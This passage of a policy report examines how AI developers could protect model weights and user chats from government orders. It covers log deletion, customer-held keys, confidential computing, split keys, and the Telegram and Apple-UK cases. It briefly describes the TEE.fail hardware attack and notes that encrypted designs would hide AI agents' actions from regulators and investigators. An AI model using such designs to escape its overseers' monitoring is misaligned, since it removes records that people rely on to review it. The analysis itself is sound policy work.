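The United States has made one promise of continued supply, which covers American chips for the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, agreed on security rules in 2024, and the American and Emirati governments later made their own agreement. According to Chavez, the Trump administration promised that access would continue as long as the Emirates follow the security terms. After the first working group met in spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad".

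The promise does not bind a later president as a statute would, and it doesn't cover demands for data. Most of the terms protect American technology from diversion to China or others. The Emirates have some protection because breaking the promise would damage Washington's reputation with a valuable customer. Chavez wants similar deals with allies to limit both cut-offs and disclosure, and wants Congress eventually to put those limits into law, because any administration can withdraw a promise and still have the power it promised not to use.

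### Where a developer could keep its weights

A developer could store its weights under any of these arrangements, but far fewer of them would let it run a frontier model for many customers. None would protect an American developer from a US demand for a copy of the weights as long as it kept a copy in the United States, which it would need to serve its American users and train its next model.

If the developer mainly feared a cut-off abroad, its best choice would probably be a locally owned licensee like Bleu, with its own chips and a copy of the weights received before any dispute. The licensee could keep the model running after an order to cut off service, though perhaps in breach of American export law, and its owners would have to decide whether to risk their American business. A ring-fenced subsidiary would be a poor substitute, because its American parent would have to obey the order.

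A European developer has better options because it has no American parent. It could keep its weights in a cloud that meets the level 4 criteria, or on its own machines with the same restrictions on log-ins and updates. American prosecutors would then struggle to find anyone to serve with an order, unless the developer had staff in the United States who could open the files. European authorities could still demand access under their own laws.

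An international organisation could offer the strongest legal protection, but that protection would also limit oversight. If the organisation's archives and premises were inviolable, a safety regulator could not inspect the model without the organisation's consent, and a court could not order it to preserve evidence after an accident. The member states would have to write inspection rights into the treaty and agree on which of them could use those rights.

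## Technical arrangements that limit what can be disclosed

Corporate arrangements affect whom a government can order to disclose information, but a developer can also limit what those people are able to disclose. If it never stored a conversation, or stored it in a form it cannot decrypt, even a court with full power over the company will get little by ordering its disclosure.

A company can be subject to a court's orders and still have little to disclose. In 2016, a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Signal, a messaging service based in San Francisco, for names, addresses, payment details and other records linked to two phone numbers. One number had no account. For the other, Signal produced only the dates when the user had joined and last connected, because it stored nothing else that the subpoena covered.

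### Inability and refusal

American courts distinguish between a recipient that cannot obey an order and one that refuses to. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors, *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, describes good-faith inability as a complete defence to criminal contempt, the offence of disobeying a court. The recipient generally has to support this defence with evidence.

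A developer that cannot decrypt its logs should explain this while the judge is still considering whether to order their disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Rylander* (1983) concerned a company president who had not given tax inspectors his companies' records. The court held that he could answer the contempt charge with evidence that he was now unable to comply. But it was too late to argue that he had lacked the records when the judge ordered him to produce them, because he should have raised that before the order. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied the same burden to a man who had produced none of the documents a judge had ordered.

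Judges are suspicious of people who arrange to be unable to comply with court orders. In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), a married couple, the Andersons, had put millions of dollars from a fraudulent investment scheme into a Cook Islands trust. When a judge ordered them to bring the money back, they faxed an instruction to the trust company. The trust's terms treated the court order as an "event of duress", so the company removed the Andersons as co-trustees and kept the money where it was. The judge did not believe they had lost control of it, held them in contempt, and jailed them for about six months. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding.

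Another defendant, Paul Bilzerian, set up and funded a Cook Islands trust during his trial, according to TaxConnections' *Another nail in the foreign asset protection trust structure*. The court did not believe that he had no assets left, and said that even if he had none, he would have no defence because he had created the problem himself.

A system programmed to lock out American staff whenever a subpoena arrived would closely resemble the Andersons' trust. Deleting logs to obstruct a federal investigation would be worse, since it can carry up to 20 years in prison. A developer is in a much stronger position if it designed its system before any dispute and for another reason, such as protecting users from hackers. American law does not generally require online services to keep logs or to be able to decrypt them. Under a 1994 wiretapping statute, even telephone companies need not decrypt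 a customer's communications unless they provided the encryption and have the means to undo it. No court seems to have ruled on a developer that deliberately made itself unable to read its users' chats, but these rules suggest that such a developer could defend the design.

### Not keeping logs

The simplest method is to delete each conversation as soon as the model has answered. The server decrypts the prompt in its working memory, the model writes an answer, and the server overwrites both without saving them to a disk. The developer must also keep the text out of backups, crash reports and the samples that safety teams review, since an order would cover any copy left there. If no copies remain, no one can obtain past conversations, including thieves, the developer's staff and its home government. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT's logs did not cover customers whose data OpenAI never stored.

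Deletion also protects users when a foreign government seizes the machines. In 2017 it emerged that Turkish investigators looking into the murder of Russia's ambassador had seized a server belonging to ExpressVPN, a service that disguises users' locations. They reportedly found no useful logs on it.

Future conversations are more exposed. Proton, a Swiss company, did not record its email users' IP addresses by default. In 2021 the Swiss authorities, acting on a French request, ordered it to start recording a climate activist's IP addresses, and it had to obey. American investigators can similarly get a wiretap order requiring a provider to help capture messages as they arrive. Deletion also leaves users without their chat history, which matters to anyone who works on the same project with a chatbot for months.

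### Keys held by the customer

Encryption lets users keep a chat history that the developer cannot read. The user's device creates a key, which the developer never receives in usable form, and the service encrypts each finished conversation before storing it. When the user reopens a chat, the device decrypts it and sends the model the text needed to continue. Lumo, a chatbot that Proton launched in July 2025, protects saved chats this way. Under a court order, Proton could hand over only encrypted text, and investigators would need the user's device or password to read it.

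Business products often offer weaker protection under a similar name. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can manage their own keys, but OpenAI's system uses the customer's key service to unlock the data whenever it has to read a chat. The customer can withdraw permission at any time, such as after a breach or a dispute with OpenAI. While permission stands, however, OpenAI can read the chats, so an American court would probably find that it controls them. Many customers also keep their keys with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which have to obey the same courts.

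With either kind of key, the model still has to read the prompt unencrypted, so a government can try to obtain it at that point. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer of Lavabit, a small American email company. Lavabit encrypted stored emails so that only the user's password could open them, but the password passed through its servers at each login. A court therefore ordered Lavabit to hand over the key that protected its connections with all its users. The owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered the key as eleven printed pages in tiny type. The judge fined the company $5,000 a day until it supplied a usable copy. Levison supplied one after two days and closed the service.

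Lavabit refused to do something it was able to do, and an appeals court upheld the contempt finding against it. A developer that encrypts chatbot histories is similarly exposed if its staff can copy prompts from the server while the model is processing them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to remove that weakness by processing data in a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. The user also needs proof that the protected area is genuine, which comes from a procedure called remote attestation. For a chatbot it works roughly as follows:

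1. The server's processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
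5. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can open it.
6. The model reads the prompt there, and the software encrypts the answer before sending it out.

The cloud company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data. If the approved software has no function for saving or exporting prompts, the developer's own engineers cannot read them either.

Several large companies already use versions of this for AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprint of each version of the software in a public log, and the phone sends data only to servers running a logged version. WhatsApp uses protected hardware to summarise messages, and Google announced a similar service for its Gemini models in November 2025. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, uses protected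 hardware for whole conversations, but with open-weight models. The best-known consumer chatbots generally still store conversations in a form their developers can read.

These systems hide the content of a user's messages better than they hide the user's identity. The operator may still know which account connected, when, from which IP address, and how much text it sent. Apple passes requests through another company's relay to hide users' IP addresses, but a developer that charges for a subscription needs some record of its customers.

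The protection also depends on the physical security of the machine. In October 2025 American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD server chips and could then forge attestations. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical tampering, which a government can carry out once it has seized a data centre. However, the attack requires preparation and is of little use for recovering prompts after the machine has been turned off.

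A government might instead order the software supplier to approve a new version that copies prompts. Apple's public log makes this hard to do secretly, because outside researchers can inspect the published software. If a developer keeps its code secret, users can confirm that the software is the approved version but have to trust someone else about what it does.

Training is harder to protect than answering prompts. Chavez thinks confidential computing increasingly protects models while they run but does not yet fully protect large-scale training. A frontier training run spreads the work over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the protection has to cover the network and storage as well as each processor. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 graphics processors, but a frontier run needs hundreds of racks.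 Engineers also need to inspect a run when something goes wrong, and any tool that lets them do this creates another way to copy the data.

### Splitting a key among several countries

A developer that needs to keep readable records could encrypt them and divide the key among people in different countries. The usual technique, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, makes the key a point on a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a curve that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 4x + 2x². It gives each holder one of the curve's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77, and then destroys its records of the key and the curve. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate the key. Two holders can't, because for every possible key there is a curve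 of this type that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different arithmetic, which ensures that two holders together learn nothing about the key.

Suppose governments seeking the records have a 30% chance of compelling any one holder. If the five chances are independent, the governments get the key only when they succeed with at least three:

- exactly three holders: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 13.2%
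- exactly four: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 2.8%
- all five: 0.3⁵ = 0.2%

The total is about 16%, roughly half the risk of leaving the key with one holder. If all five holders are subsidiaries of one parent, a government that can compel the parent gets every share at once, so the risk returns to 30%.

| Who controls the five holders | Chance of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Nobody controls more than one | 16% |
| One parent controls two | 22% |
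| One parent controls three | 30% |
| One parent controls all five | 30% |

As the third row shows, a developer could easily lose the benefit of the scheme by choosing three holders with the same parent, because the two independent holders then add no protection. Splitting also helps only if each holder is fairly hard to compel. If the chance of compelling each holder is 60%, the chance of compelling at least three of the five is 68%, so a single holder would be safer.

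Real holders would not be fully independent either, because governments help one another. Placing shares in Washington, London and Canberra would be a poor choice, since the United States has data agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia. But three uncooperative governments could stop the holders in their countries from taking part, and the developer would lose access to its own records.

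Someone also has to combine the shares of the key whenever the service needs the data. A split key therefore suits an archive that people open a few times a year. A chatbot that loads old conversations all day would have to collect the shares automatically, and whoever ran that software could obtain the key without asking the holders. No major AI developer is publicly known to protect its users' logs with a split key.

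### Telegram's divided keys

Telegram claims to use such a scheme for its ordinary chats. Its *End-to-End Encryption FAQ* describes data centres under different legal entities in several jurisdictions, with the decryption keys split into parts and kept away from the data they protect. The company concludes that governments would need court orders from several countries to get any of the data. It also offers "secret chats", which only the users' own devices can decrypt.

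The FAQ does not name the entities or explain who controls them. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, owns the company, so if he can give orders to all of them, the arrangement resembles the last row of the table. Ordinary chats also appear immediately on any device a user logs in to, and Telegram's servers can search them, so the servers must be able to use the keys at all times.

Telegram cites this design in its FAQ when it claims to have disclosed "0 bytes of user data" to anyone. That claim was doubtful even before Durov's arrest in France, because Der Spiegel reported in 2022 that Telegram had given German federal police data on suspects in several child abuse and terrorism cases. *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* (Schneider, 2024) notes that when Telegram broadened its disclosure policy after the arrest, it also removed a "warrant canary", a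 statement that it had received no secret government demands. In the first quarter of 2025, Telegram gave authorities data on 22,777 users, up from 5,826 a year earlier, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*.

*Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026) describes one of these disclosures. American prosecutors had obtained a court order under the Stored Communications Act in a case about the October 2023 attacks on Israel. Telegram sent them the information they wanted, which was a user's ID, phone number and an IP address with the time of its use. It wrote that it was doing so "voluntarily" and still did not accept that it was subject to American jurisdiction.

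Telegram said in June 2025 that it had never given private messages to third parties, according to Meduza's *Chats and punishment* (2025). The known disclosures are consistent with this, since they are account records, which the split keys may never have protected. Nobody has publicly shown that a government defeated the scheme. However, one man's arrest in one country seems to have changed what Telegram gives to governments everywhere, which would be surprising if independent entities each had to agree.

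A government may also block a service that says it cannot comply with a demand for disclosure. When Russia demanded Telegram's encryption keys, Durov said complying was technically impossible, and in 2018 a Moscow court ordered the service blocked, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Russia lifted the block in 2020.

### Britain's notices to Apple

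A government can also order a company to make itself able to read data that it currently cannot. Britain has used this power against Apple in a dispute over iCloud, which stores users' backups and files. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection creates and keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices. Apple therefore cannot read the protected files even under a lawful demand, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains.

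In January 2025 the British Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, such a notice can require a company to change its products so that it can comply with later surveillance warrants. The notice does not itself require the company to hand over anyone's data, and the company is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists. Computer Weekly reported that the notice covered all data on iCloud, citing a tribunal document based on "assumed facts" because the government would not confirm the actual facts.

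Apple withdrew the setting from new British users in February 2025 and gave existing users time to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. The Record suggests that this effectively satisfied the notice, while Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* reports that Apple says it never built a back door. Both could be partly right. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to British users' ordinary backups and can answer warrants for them, but withdrawing it would not have satisfied a demand for access to protected files worldwide.

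The American government then intervened. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Liberty (2026), a human rights group challenging the notices with Privacy International, says the order covers British iCloud users. If these accounts are right, Apple's legal base in the United States brought it help from the American government, but that help mainly protected American citizens.

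Apple brought a case in early 2025, which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) dismissed because circumstances had changed. Apple started another in July 2026. The government still refused to say whether any notice existed, although it had allowed Apple to brief the US vice-president and attorney general, according to a letter to the tribunal from two members of Congress.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's secrecy argument and confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that later proceedings will decide whether the public can learn what the notice requires. The parties expect a hearing on the notice's legality in the first half of 2027. According to Digitec, Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government dictate which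 security features a company offers or order the interception of communications outside Britain.

The tribunal's decision will also matter to AI developers. The Act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, which probably includes a chatbot with saved conversations. If Apple loses, the Home Office could argue that a developer must keep the ability to decrypt British users' chats. The developer could comply, withdraw the protection in Britain as Apple did, or leave the British market. A public log of software versions would make secret compliance difficult, because the change would be visible.

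### Why weights are harder to protect than logs

A developer can run a chatbot without keeping logs, which leaves it with no logs to disclose. It needs the weights to run the model, so it cannot protect them from disclosure in the same way.

| Method | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Not keeping a copy | Protects past conversations | Impossible while the model is in use |
| Keys held by the owner | Protects a user's saved chats from the developer | Protects the developer's stored copy from its cloud company |
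| Confidential computing | Can hide prompts from the host and the developer | Can hide a running copy from the host |
| Split key | Suits archives that people rarely open | Suits a backup, but not a copy in use |

Confidential computing is the most useful of these for a developer that rents machines abroad. Suppose Heron, the invented developer in San Francisco, wants to run its model in a local company's data centre in Singapore. Heron encrypts the weights before sending them. The machine in Singapore proves that it is running Heron's approved software, and a key server in San Francisco then releases the key to the machine's protected area. If the Singapore police order the local company to hand over the weights, the company can give them only an encrypted file. If the police unplug the machine, the readable copy in its memory disappears.

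Google sells a version of Gemini that customers can run in their own data centres, using Nvidia's protected hardware. The customer's prompts stay on its own premises, and Google can still keep the weights from the customer. However, the arrangement depends on the hardware being secure. A government that had the machine would have a much stronger reason to attempt an attack like TEE.fail for the weights than for one person's chats, because the weights are worth far more.

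The protection in Singapore does nothing against an American order, because Heron can still decrypt its own copy in San Francisco. The key server also makes it easier for the American government to cut off the service, because the Singapore machines cannot reload the model after a restart if Heron has to stop releasing keys. Putting the key server in Singapore would reduce that risk, but would also give the Singapore government something new to demand.

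### What regulators and investigators would lose

A developer that cannot read its users' chats cannot search them for crimes. Developers use logs to find hackers among their customers and to reconstruct what an AI agent did before an accident. They could keep records of their own tests without exposing users, but if an agent caused damage while working for a customer whose data the developer never stored, the only record might be on the customer's computers. Courts would also lose evidence, including chats that might clear a suspect.

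Regulators already depend on developers' cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use and found that fifteen could already be done with commercial technology. This finding assumes that the company cooperates and that users have no more than moderate ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. If a technical arrangement hides prompts from the developer, even a cooperative company may have nothing to disclose.

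Encrypting a customer's data would not remove the cloud company's billing and usage records, which Heim and colleagues argue can help investigators trace an incident to a customer. They also think that confidential computing could eventually let developers prove some facts, such as whether they had run a particular safety test, without revealing the underlying data. This would help a regulator that already knew which facts to check, but not an investigator trying to explain something unexpected.

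A developer could also run an automatic check for dangerous requests inside the protected area and report only those the check flagged. Governments might then demand that it look for other things. Apple met strong criticism in 2021 when it proposed checking files on users' devices for child abuse images, and it dropped the plan the following year, according to The Record.

Another compromise would be to keep encrypted logs for a month and split the key among, say, the developer, a safety regulator, a court officer and two independent bodies in other countries. After a serious accident, any three of the five holders could together open the relevant records. Users would lose the protection of immediate deletion, and a government might still order the developer to copy prompts before encrypting them. But no holder could open the archive alone, and investigators would have records to examine.
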